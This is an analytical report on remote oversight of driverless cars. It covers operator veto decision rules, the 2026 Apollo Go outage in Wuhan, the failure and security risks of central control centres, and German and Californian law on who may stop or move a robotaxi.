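Suppose that wrongly passing a loading school bus does $10,000 of harm on average, since most such passes hurt nobody, and that waiting another minute costs $2. The car should then go only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 5,000. If passing is equally likely to be right or wrong before an operator answers, and operators are right 99 times in 100, one "go" leaves a 1 in 100 chance of error, 50 times too high. Two independent "go" answers reduce the chance to about 1 in 9,800, which is low enough. If both operators see the same images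 and the second "go" therefore reduces the chance only tenfold, it is still about 1 in 1,000, and the car should keep waiting.

The rule also works when waiting is dangerous. If the car has stopped somewhere exposed and another minute of waiting costs $500, the limit rises to 1 in 20, and one operator's "go" is enough. Always requiring two answers would leave the car in danger longer.

In Austin, the empty Waymo car could have treated the first "No" as a reason to look again, and set off when the bus's stop arms folded in. A bus picking up pupils usually moves off within a minute or two, and the car had no passenger to delay.

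## What happens when the centre fails or is attacked

A fault at the centre can affect every car it serves, while a wrong answer from one operator affects only one car. Central control lets a company take a whole fleet off the road quickly when something is wrong with it, but it also means that one mistake can stop every car at once, wherever each happens to be. In March 2026 about a hundred cars in Wuhan, in central China, stopped at once, though nobody has yet published a full explanation.

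### The Wuhan outage

The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March they stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, and police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other press estimates range from 80 to about 200.

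One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Lu told reporters, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*, that lorries were passing fast on both sides and the car's SOS call would not connect. The car eventually drove itself to the shoulder, but he still didn't dare get out because he could see nowhere to walk. He left only when police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

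Another passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out alone, according to The Republic. The doors opened, but that was little help to people stopped on an elevated road. Videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries.

The five-minute promise may be realistic when one car breaks down. If ten crews had to rescue 100 cars and each rescue took half an hour (invented figures), the last passengers would wait five hours.

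### What is known about the cause

The only official explanation is the police's preliminary one, a "system failure". Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the findings would be made public. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still had not done so by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

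The press has offered two explanations. The first is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. Customer service also told passengers that the network was to blame, but an agent's explanation during an outage is weak evidence. Some later Chinese articles present a cloud fault as settled but cite no source.

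The second explanation is that someone ordered the cars to stop. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* reports a preliminary finding that a Baidu engineer, without authorisation, instructed moving cars to stop where they were and collect data. The article relays Nikkei Asia and Reuters, and Carscoops (2026) attributes the same story to an unnamed source. The investigators' final report was due by the end of May, but no published version has confirmed or corrected the claim.

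Lu's car drove itself to the shoulder, so its sensors and driving software were presumably working by then. That is consistent with the cars having responded badly either to receiving nothing from the centre or to an order. In both cases, cars that could probably have reached a safer place stopped in traffic instead.

### China's response

Wang and Woo reported for Reuters that on 14 April three ministries ordered local governments to inspect their own road-test programmes and strengthen oversight. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies therefore could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped altogether, while rivals such as Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

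The freeze has since eased. Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and began issuing permits again in some cities in July. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go cars reappeared on Wuhan's streets in early July, some with safety drivers. By August residents could hail them in some outer districts, but not in the busy centre. In Caidian, one of those outer districts, FintecDaily found that people could wait a long time without any car accepting their order.

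China also published its first mandatory safety standard for driverless vehicles on 4 August, to take effect on 1 July 2027. The standard sets out when and how a vehicle must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that it also covers remote assistance. Baidu's Apollo business helped draft the standard.

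数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes the draft completed in June, which requires the automated driving system to work out a reasonable response on board if the connection becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to remote staff. This is a good rule for a lost connection, but it would not clearly cover a car that receives an order to stop over a working connection.

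### Four failures and their defaults

A centre can fail its vehicles in several ways, and they need somewhat different responses.

| Failure | Which cars it affects | What a moving car should do |
|---|---|---|
| One car's link drops | One car, often for seconds | Drive through short gaps; after a longer one, find a safe place to pull over |
| A region's mobile network fails | Every car in the area | Pull over somewhere safe, without waiting for confirmations that cannot arrive, and take no new passengers |
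| The centre goes down | Every car it serves | Switch to another centre; if none responds, pull over somewhere safe |
| Someone sends the whole fleet a wrong command | Every car that receives it | Check the command against its surroundings, and carry out a stop order only where stopping is safe |

The first three look the same from inside the car because the messages stop arriving. A second mobile network or a separate server could help the car tell them apart, but a designer can't count on having either. The car's default response when messages stop should therefore depend mainly on where it is and what it is doing. For example, a car parked at the kerb can wait as long as necessary, but a car in a fast lane needs to move out of that lane.

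The car also shouldn't react too soon to a lost signal. At 50 km/h, it takes 29 seconds to cross a 400-metre stretch without signal, so a car that pulled over after ten seconds would do so on every trip through that stretch. But it shouldn't drive on indefinitely either. If it needed help as often as Cruise's cars did in 2023, once every four or five miles, it would have about a one-in-five chance of needing help in the next mile. It should head for the nearest good stopping place rather than finish a ten-mile trip.

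A default for when the centre goes silent doesn't help against a wrong command, because the car receives a valid order from a trusted sender. The rule suggested earlier for vetoes on moving cars would work here too. On an elevated road, the car would carry on to the shoulder or the next exit before stopping as ordered.

### Why stopping in lane is a poor default

Stopping in lane is attractive because it is simple and needs no map, no gap in the next lane and no working connection. An industry insider quoted by HK01 suggested that the Wuhan cars had triggered a safety self-check after encountering something unexpected, and called this an active strategy for keeping the system safe. The standard definition of a minimal risk condition would also allow a stop in lane.

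The danger of a stopped car grows with the number of drivers who have to avoid it. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, and each driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the car (both figures are invented). Over two hours, 2,400 drivers pass, and the chance of at least one collision is about 21%. Driving for another minute to reach a proper shoulder would avoid nearly all of that risk.

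The risk also increases when many cars stop together. The stopped cars delay the crews sent to rescue them, and a queue behind one can trap another car that could still drive. Designers who tested the default only on single cars would miss this, just as small outages had not prepared Waymo for the San Francisco blackout.

Stopping in lane is still justified as a last resort. A car whose sensors have failed shouldn't change lanes to reach a shoulder it can't detect, and a car that may have a person underneath it shouldn't move at all.

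### Spare centres

Most of the seven American companies that wrote to Senator Markey described some version of the safe stop, but they differ more in how they back up the centre itself.

Waymo's system automatically reassigns the work if one of its four centres goes down. Zoox wrote that it has several centres so that operations can continue through an emergency at one of them, such as a fire drill. Aurora's specialists work in Texas and Pennsylvania, and Tesla's team in Palo Alto backs up the one in Austin. Motional described a single centre in Las Vegas, and May Mobility described one in Ann Arbor. A fire alarm at either centre would presumably leave that company's vehicles without remote help until staff returned.

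A backup centre helps only if its staff have time to take on extra work. In the earlier example, Waymo's 70 agents were busy 71% of the time. If they were spread evenly over four centres and one closed, the remaining agents would be busy 95% of the time and could just about keep up. If two closed, requests would arrive 43% faster than the remaining agents could answer them. Waymo has about half its agents in the Philippines, so losing the connection to that country could have the same effect as closing two centres.

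Extra centres also don't protect against a fault in something they share. If all four receive requests through the same software and that software fails, all four stop responding at once. This is another common-mode fault, and it may be what happened in Wuhan if the cloud explanation is right. Under the other explanation, extra centres would only have added places from which the order could be sent.

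### What a stolen operator account could do

An intruder who takes over an operator's account gains only the powers that the account has. The intruder could therefore do more damage if operators can give vehicles binding commands than if they can only advise them.

| The account may | Worst result of misuse | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advise on requests | The car acts on a false answer to a question it could not settle, such as whether a light is red | The car rejects paths that it detects as blocked |
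| Forbid a waiting car to set off | Cars stand still and passengers are late | Another operator can lift the veto |
| Stop a moving car | The car stands in a live lane | The car chooses where to stop |
| Command a car to move | The car hits someone | An on-board checker and a speed cap |
| Give orders to the whole fleet | Any of these, to every car at once | Two approvals, and a small first batch |

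Advice is safer than command, but it can still cause harm. An operator's mistaken "No" sent a car past a school bus in Austin. The biggest difference is in how many cars each can affect. An account that answers one request every 20 seconds can affect at most 180 cars an hour, while an order to a fleet of 3,000 can reach every car within seconds, before anyone at the centre notices the problem.

### Reducing the harm

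The companies' letters describe fairly conventional protection for accounts. Waymo and Tesla require hardware-based multi-factor authentication, so a password does not work without a physical device. Zoox's vehicles communicate over a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join. May Mobility blocks both unauthorised and expired commands.

Authentication blocks outsiders, but other measures are needed to stop an employee who is entitled to log in. If the reports about the engineer in Wuhan are right, he may have had valid credentials, in which case a better login would have made no difference.

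One defence is to limit what each account can do. Waymo gives agents only the features they have been certified for, and enforces this through systems the agents cannot access. Tesla's operators can't connect to a car whenever they like, because internal software assigns the connections. Aurora goes furthest by leaving out remote driving altogether, as Interiano explained to the senator, but this means nobody can drive its vehicles remotely even when that might help.

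Where a company allows remote driving, a speed cap reduces the damage. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph has one ninth of the energy it would have at 30 mph. The vehicle has to enforce the cap itself, because a limit that exists only at the centre gives no protection when the centre fails or is attacked.

Logs mostly help after an incident. Aurora links every recorded session to a specialist's personal identification, and Tesla audits selected sessions weekly. A weekly audit would find a bad fleet-wide order days too late. Software that monitors the log in real time could suspend an account that stops ten cars in a minute, which no honest operator would normally need to do.

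Orders to the whole fleet should require approval from more than one person. None of the seven letters mentions such a rule or describes fleet-wide orders, so it isn't clear how the companies handle them. With this rule, a thief would need access to two accounts, and an impatient engineer would have to get a colleague's approval. The software would have to enforce the rule, because someone already acting without authorisation could ignore a written policy.

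The second person also needs enough information to judge the command. Two engineers who read only "stop and collect data" might both approve it. If the screen also showed that 60 of the cars were on fast roads, one of them would probably object.

Sending the order to a few cars first would catch some mistakes that both people missed. For a fleet of 1,000, the system could stop 10 cars, wait ten minutes, stop 100, wait again, and then stop the rest. A mistake like the one reported in Wuhan would have stranded 10 cars. Stopping the whole fleet would take 20 minutes longer, which is fine for collecting data but not for an emergency. An order to take no new passengers does little harm if it is wrong, so one person could reasonably send it to every car immediately.

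### Correcting a whole fleet at once

The strongest argument for central control is that companies have already used it well. In June 2025 demonstrators in Los Angeles destroyed or damaged at least six Waymo cars. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its downtown service and paused it again during later protests. Waymo also suspended service during the San Francisco blackout and later changed its cars' software. After the school bus violations of autumn 2025, it updated more than 3,000 vehicles without repairing them one by one. Baidu took its fleet out of service across Wuhan the day after the outage.

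These are real advantages, and no one could do the same with 3,000 human taxi drivers. But the companies achieved them by suspending passenger service, recalling cars to a depot and changing their software. None of the examples needed an order that made moving cars stop on the spot.

Software updates carry a similar risk to fleet-wide commands, because a faulty one can also reach every car. The school bus fault came from an update, and the violations continued after the fix, so being able to update a fleet quickly does not guarantee that the update will be right. As with a stop order, it makes sense to try each release on a small part of the fleet first.

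The hardest case for this view is a defect so dangerous that each extra minute of driving adds serious risk. Suppose 1,000 cars are on busy roads and each needs two minutes to pull over safely. Together they would drive for another 33 hours. If they instead stopped in their lanes for only five minutes, the traffic figures above imply about ten collisions. Stopping in the lane would therefore be the better order only if the defect made each car crash more than once every three hours or so of driving. A company would almost certainly notice a defect that severe without a central override.

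## Who may override whom in law

Six parties may have some authority over a moving driverless car: the automated driving system (ADS), the passengers, the remote operator, the company, the police and fire crews, and the regulator. Neither German nor Californian law ranks all six in one place. But Germany has clear rules on the first three and California has detailed rules on police and fire crews, and together these settle many of the possible conflicts.

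### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's rules are in sections 1d to 1l of its Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026. They give the technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, two main powers. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time and can approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

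In a typical case, a van blocks the lane beside a solid white line. The driverless vehicle stops, proposes a way past and sends the supervisor data about the scene. She has to release the manoeuvre if the data let her assess the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. If she can't tell what is happening, she has no duty to release it, and the vehicle stays where it is. Once she releases it, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

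When the vehicle is stuck for some other reason, the supervisor can prescribe a manoeuvre of her own, but the vehicle must check it first. If the manoeuvre would endanger people in traffic or nearby, the vehicle must refuse it and put itself into a minimal risk condition. The law makes no such exception for deactivation, so the supervisor can always make the vehicle stop.

The duty to refuse covers only danger to people. It does not apply if a prescribed manoeuvre would merely scrape a parked car, though the vehicle's accident-avoidance system, which the Act requires separately, may prevent the damage.

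Deactivation puts the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, which the German Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This is stricter than the SAE definition. Under the Act, a car on an elevated road like the one in Wuhan should look for a shoulder or an exit before it stops.

The Act allows anyone on board, as well as the supervisor, to deactivate the vehicle, although Library of Congress (2021) mentions only the supervisor in its English summary of this rule. The Act has no rule on whether the supervisor may then restart the vehicle against a passenger's wishes.

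German law already lets a remote supervisor issue a binding stop order, but she seldom has a reason to use it. She may deactivate the vehicle whenever she likes, but the law obliges her to do so only when the vehicle signals that she should. The vehicle must also be able to drive without permanent monitoring, so she will usually not be watching. Like any veto that depends on the vehicle flagging a problem, her power therefore does little about dangers that the automated driving system misses.

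The vehicle also has to reach a minimal risk condition when it loses its radio link to the supervisor. A literal reading would require a car to pull over at every short gap in coverage, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how long a gap must last to count as a lost link.

### The treaty behind the stop power

Compliance with an international treaty, as well as safety, was a reason for giving a human this power. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a presentation by Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, lists the choices behind the country's 2021 law, including no driver, no remote driving, and technical supervision in line with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

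The convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. A person who can always switch the car off partly meets that requirement. Under a new article, in force since July 2022, an ADS that complies with national rules can satisfy the requirement for a driver. The convention is therefore a weaker reason to keep a human who can stop the car than it was in 2021, though the safety arguments are unaffected.

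Germany regulates remote driving separately from autonomous driving, in an ordinance that took effect in December 2025. Its draft, published by the European Commission (2024), covers vehicles that a person outside steers with remote-control equipment, and does not change the sections on autonomous vehicles. A technical supervisor who deactivates a car does not steer it, so she does not become a remote driver.

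Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A remote human who continuously watches a car, ready to veto its actions, might take it out of that legal category, but one who answers the vehicle's requests probably would not. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to prefer designs in which the vehicle contacts the human first.

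Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has also required driverless services to appoint a supervisor, and they must obtain a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission.

### Which remote staff may work abroad

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They require both remote drivers and remote assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company whose remote staff only advise the vehicle must therefore still give them a way to stop it. The duties are in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*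 extends them to vehicles in commercial service.

The rules also require remote staff to hold a valid driving licence, which partly answers the complaint in Senator Markey's letter that many did not need one. But the DMV told the committee that a foreign licence counts as valid, so staff may still work abroad. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although fatigue causes mistakes with both types of vehicle.

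On 30 September 2026 the governor signed Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires a remote driver to be in the United States and hold a licence of the right class that is valid in California. The rule does not mention remote assistants, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can keep answering requests as long as they do not drive.

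In its findings at the start of the statute, the legislature states that anyone "providing remote input" to a vehicle must be in the United States, to reduce the risk of longer delays. Findings explain why legislators passed a law but do not normally impose duties, and the duty that follows in this statute is narrower than the findings.

In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, Reason Foundation objected that an earlier version of the bill put the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants despite the great differences between their jobs. The version that passed the state senate still covered assistants, according to Senator Cortese's office. By the time the office published *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, only drivers had to be in the country.

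The narrower rule, which excludes remote assistants, is better on latency grounds because a short delay matters far more for steering than for answering questions. The case for covering assistants rests more on accountability, because a Californian court can more easily reach an assistant in Michigan than one in Manila.

The senator's office summarised the licence requirement as a "U.S. driver's license", but the statute does not require one. If the DMV keeps treating foreign licences as valid, a remote driver in Texas could perhaps qualify with a Philippine licence. That was presumably not the intention, and the DMV could close the gap by rule before 2028.

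An operator with a veto could count as either a remote assistant or a remote driver. SB 1246 describes a remote assistant as someone who can, among other things, alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. An operator who orders a stop but lets the car choose where is therefore probably an assistant, who may work anywhere. If her button applies the brakes directly, she is probably a driver. A company could thus keep its staff abroad by letting the car choose where to stop, which is also the safer design.

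### What emergency crews may order

California already lets emergency crews have a driverless car stopped or moved. A company must answer their calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the vehicle has an override system on board, police and firefighters must have access to it. Heavy trucks are exempt from the override access rule but not the telephone rule.

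Officials can also clear a whole area by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message" that gives a location and a duration. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This is one of the few fleet-wide orders that the law requires companies to carry out.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction, so a car that takes longer to leave does not by itself break the statute. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed its draft definition of the avoidance area after companies and others complained that it went beyond the statute. But California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that cars inside the area must leave and that violations may lead to limits on a company's permit. A company could therefore send its direction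 on time and still face a penalty if its cars did not follow it.

SB 1246 adds rules for robotaxis that have no steering wheel or pedals. From July 2028 remote staff must be able to do three things with such a car:

- put it in neutral, so that a crew can push it;
- make it move as an official directs;
- switch it off and keep it where it is until an official directs otherwise.

The last of these specifies who may lift a stop order, which most override designs leave open. Here the official decides, and the company cannot restart the car just because it thinks the danger is over.

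Once SB 1246 takes effect, a company must immediately send a technician if its remote staff cannot solve the problem. Until then, companies have no duty to send anyone to the scene, as Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, which argues for the bill on behalf of California's cities.

### What a blocked fire engine costs the company

Under SB 1246, a city attorney or county counsel can sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it fails to send a required technician or to warn the authorities about a fleet-wide failure. The court can also impose up to $10,000 for each vehicle that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, which may be long after the vehicle stopped.

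These sums are modest. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the San Francisco blackout. Under this rule, the company would have owed at most $30,000 for those three, and only if each had stayed in the way long enough. Even if all 63 or so cars that people had to retrieve that day had blocked emergency crews for more than half an hour, the limit would have been about $630,000.

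The clock's starting point also leaves a gap. A dispatcher stuck on hold, as one was for 53 minutes during the blackout, has arguably not requested a technician yet, so the clock might never start. The company would be breaking the 30-second rule, but the new penalties don't cover that. The main sanction for breaking that rule is that the DMV may not renew or expand the permit of a company that can't certify compliance. A better rule would start the clock when the official first tries to reach the company.

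SB 1246 also requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, unless a wider failure of the telecommunications network prevents it. No company can always respond immediately, since many requests sometimes arrive at once, so a court or the DMV will have to decide how long a wait still counts as immediate. The requirement is still useful because it makes no exception for a failure of traffic lights, so companies will have to plan for one.

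### Who prevails in each conflict

Regulators can overrule the companies in both Germany and California. In Germany, a company that challenges the loss of its vehicle approval or operating area must stop driving while the challenge proceeds. Until recently, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars kept blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. Under the new rules, the DMV can impose such a cut or restrict where, when and in what weather the cars drive.

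The table compares German and Californian law. "No rule" means there is none in the German sections on autonomous vehicles or, for California, in either SB 1246 or the section on emergency crews.

| Conflict | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| The remote operator orders a stop, but the ADS would drive on | The operator prevails, and the ADS chooses the place | The operator must be able to immobilise the car |
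| The remote operator orders a movement that the ADS rates as dangerous to people | The ADS must refuse | No rule, so the company's design decides |
| A passenger wants to stop, but the ADS or the operator wants to drive on | The passenger prevails | No rule |
| A passenger wants to drive on, but the operator orders a stop | The operator prevails | The operator must be able to immobilise the car |
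| Police order a stop, but the company wants to drive on | The police prevail under general traffic law | The company must be able to immobilise the car |
| Police order a movement that the ADS rates as dangerous | Police signals outrank traffic rules, but the duty of care remains | The company must be able to make the car move; there is no stated exception for danger |
| An official closes an area, but a passenger's destination is inside | No rule | The company must direct its cars to stay out |
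| The company wants to drive on, but its own operator wants to stop | The operator has the power, but nothing shields her from her employer | No rule |
| Two officials give opposite orders | No rule | No rule |
| The regulator withdraws permission, but the company objects | The regulator prevails, even during a challenge | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |

The most serious gap is in California's rule on movement ordered by the police. A good model is Germany's general traffic regulations, which require everyone to follow a police officer's signals over signs, lights and other rules, but still to take care. A human driver would wait if an officer waved the car forward without noticing a child near it, or if a firefighter directed it over a hose and a colleague stepped out. A company in California would be wise to let its cars do the same, but it would have to rely on a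 court to excuse the delay if it held up a fire engine.

As for the company and its own operator, German law makes the supervisor a separate person with duties of her own and requires the vehicle's keeper to make sure that someone performs them. But it does not stop the keeper from reprimanding a supervisor who halts cars too often. Her power to stop a car would be more than nominal if she had a right to use it in good faith without penalty.

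Outside these two places the ranking is less complete. Texas, where the school bus incident happened, treats the owner of the ADS as the vehicle's operator under its traffic law, and since 2026 has required driverless commercial services to hold state authorisation. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set federal safety standards and give the federal road safety regulator more authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The Californian legislature may have had such a law in mind when it declared in SB 1246 that licensing drivers and controlling traffic are traditional powers of the states.

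### Should the police be able to move a car?

The case for police control is strongest when a car is in the way. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin, somebody needed to move it within seconds, and the ambulance crew were the people who could see where it should go. A human driver would have responded to a shout. A company that removes the driver ought to replace this ability to respond, and letting police order the car moved is a reasonable way to do so.

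One objection is that overrides could be abused. Someone who impersonates a dispatcher could clear a district of robotaxis or send a car with a passenger to a quiet street. The two-minute limit on geofencing messages makes this harder to prevent, because it leaves the company little time to verify the sender. A company can reduce the risk by registering officials in advance. The statute helps a little by giving companies up to 30 business days to set up the arrangements after an official gives notice of intent to send such messages.

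An honest officer can also misuse the power. In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver. Remotely stopping a robotaxi to question its passenger would presumably need the same justification as stopping an ordinary car. Ordering the car to drive the passenger to a police station would be closer to an arrest, but SB 1246 does not distinguish that order from one to move an empty car away from a fire hydrant.

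The other objection is mission creep, where officials gradually use an emergency power for routine purposes. SB 1246 gives it some support. Existing law covers dispatchers, police officers and first responders, but the bill's new chapter extends the term "emergency response official" to traffic and parking enforcement staff. The rule for cars without a steering wheel also does not require an emergency, so from 2028 a parking officer may be able to have such a robotaxi moved for being badly parked.

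This extension is fairly harmless, since parking officers are often the first to find a car blocking a bus lane and can already have an ordinary car towed. The geofencing power is more worrying. It requires an emergency, but the definition includes a sudden threat to property, which could cover many protests. The message must state how long the closure will last, but the law sets no maximum, and the official may extend it. Keeping robotaxis away from a demonstration might protect the cars, as Waymo's own suspensions did in Los Angeles, but it would also make it harder for some people to get there or leave.

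One important safeguard in California is that officials do not control the cars directly. They give their orders to a person at the company, who can check who is calling and what is around the car. Direct control would be faster, but it would create more accounts for a thief to steal and remove the only person who might question an order. The difference in speed at the scene should be small if the company does answer within 30 seconds.

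From 2028 companies must keep data on requests from emergency officials and send that data to the DMV every quarter. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. The public may then learn how many requests Waymo received, but not which police force made them or why. Publishing the figures by agency would make it much easier to detect routine use of an emergency power.

### Many may stop it, few may move it

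One way to rank these claims would be to let many people order a stop but only a few order a movement, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless movement. The same reasoning supports making vetoes binding but not commands. The German Act comes close to this ranking. Passengers and the supervisor can stop the vehicle, but only the supervisor can order a movement, and the ADS must refuse if the movement would endanger people.

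A "stop" command has to mean "stop at the next safe place", or a nervous passenger could strand the car on a level crossing. The German definition of a minimal risk condition meets this requirement, provided the vehicle can detect where it is.

Letting passengers stop a driverless car also means accepting some needless stops. Waymo makes more than a million passenger trips a month in California. If passengers stopped one trip in 10,000 without a good reason (an invented rate), there would be over 100 needless stops a month, or three or four a day. These would be spread across the state and mostly beside a kerb, so they are worth accepting to give frightened passengers a way to stop the car. It would be reckless to let people give orders to a whole fleet as freely.

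Blocked emergency crews are a harder case, because a stop order is useless when the car has already stopped in front of an ambulance. The few people allowed to order a car to move must therefore include someone the crew can reach at once. California has a reasonable approach, in which the crew decides where the car should go, the remote operator passes on the order, and the crew can push the car in neutral if that fails. The approach would be better if it also required the car to refuse any movement that would hit someone.

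The principle gives the wrong result when stopping endangers the passenger. A man with no legal authority can stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it, and a passenger he is threatening cannot order it to drive away. Letting her order the car forward would be dangerous, since she might send it into him. She needs a remote operator who answers quickly and can suggest a way around him, and she may also need a way to cancel a stop she requested earlier.

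The principle does not cover who may cancel a stop. If everyone who can order a stop can also keep it in force, one passenger can hold a car in a junction. A sensible default would let the person who ordered a stop lift it, and let an official overrule anybody else's stop. The remote operator could overrule a passenger's stop only to move the car somewhere safer, such as to the kerb where the passenger can get out. Neither Germany nor California has such a rule in these statutes.

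### Who answers for a wrong approval

If a supervisor wrongly approves a manoeuvre and the car injures someone, compensation is fairly easy to obtain under German law, because the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, is liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault. A research paper from the German parliament, Bundestag (2026), also discusses the technical supervisor as a new party who can be liable, and a shift of liability towards the manufacturer.

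It hardly matters to the victim at first whether the supervisor or the software made the mistake, because the keeper or its insurer pays. They can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was defective. The 2021 reform, which the German federal government introduced as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, also changed the law on compulsory insurance to require the keeper to insure the supervisor. This makes the supervisor, a modestly paid employee, less likely to end up paying for a crash.

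German law also requires the keeper to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, including the commands sent to the vehicle, when she approved manoeuvres, and the latency of the connection. People with a claim arising from a crash can demand the data they need. These records should show whether the supervisor approved the manoeuvre and how delayed her view may have been. The required data do not expressly include the vehicle's refusals, but an investigator could often infer a refusal from a command that the vehicle did not carry out.

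Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a company should be allowed to act as the technical supervisor, because an organisation with clearly assigned roles would make large fleets more practical to run. This makes sense for a centre where any of 70 agents may take the next request. But the authorities can currently obtain the name and qualifications of the person who acts as supervisor, and they should keep that right. The company could bear the legal responsibility and still record which agent answered each request.

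Similarly, under a 2018 UK law, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays the victim when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. In Shenzhen, China, the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle must pay first when the vehicle is at fault, and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay court judgments for collisions their vehicles cause, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. This ensures that money is available, but the victim still has to win the judgment. To do so, she may have to prove a defect in the software, which Koopman warns is costly. Under a rule like Germany's or Britain's, she would not have to prove one.

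A wrong approval can also lead a vehicle to break a traffic rule without hurting anyone, as in Austin. Since 1 July 2026, Californian police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The Assembly committee noted that the notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and might eventually lose their licence. The DMV can impose its new restrictions, but it is unclear how many notices would lead it to do so.

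### Who answers for a wrong veto or a refusal

A wrong veto usually injures nobody, which leaves much less to claim. A passenger who misses a flight because an operator held the car for ten minutes would have to rely on her contract with the company, which may well exclude such losses. In Germany the supervisor may have broken the law, because supervisors must release a safe manoeuvre once they can assess it. That duty is valuable mainly because it stops a centre from assuming that a refusal can never be wrong.

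If a supervisor's veto leaves a car standing in a dangerous place and another driver hits it, German law may treat the crash as part of the vehicle's operation and make the keeper pay, even though the car was not moving. The keeper might blame the supervisor for ordering the stop, but under the Act the vehicle chooses where to stop, so the manufacturer would often be responsible for a bad stopping place.

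Liability is least settled when a vehicle rejects a remote instruction. In Germany, the Act requires a vehicle to reject a dangerous manoeuvre, so nobody should be liable for the delay. But if the vehicle rejects an instruction because it has misclassified a plastic bag as a child, the delay may harm a patient in an ambulance behind it. She would have to prove that the delay made her condition worse, which is often difficult, and that the misclassification amounted to a defect.

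Under SB 1246 the company could owe up to $10,000 for the same refusal, once 30 minutes had passed since the request for a technician. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was an isolated case, and may also consider circumstances beyond the manufacturer's reasonable control. The company could hardly claim that its own software was beyond its control, but it could argue that the car had good reason to stay put, if its records support that.

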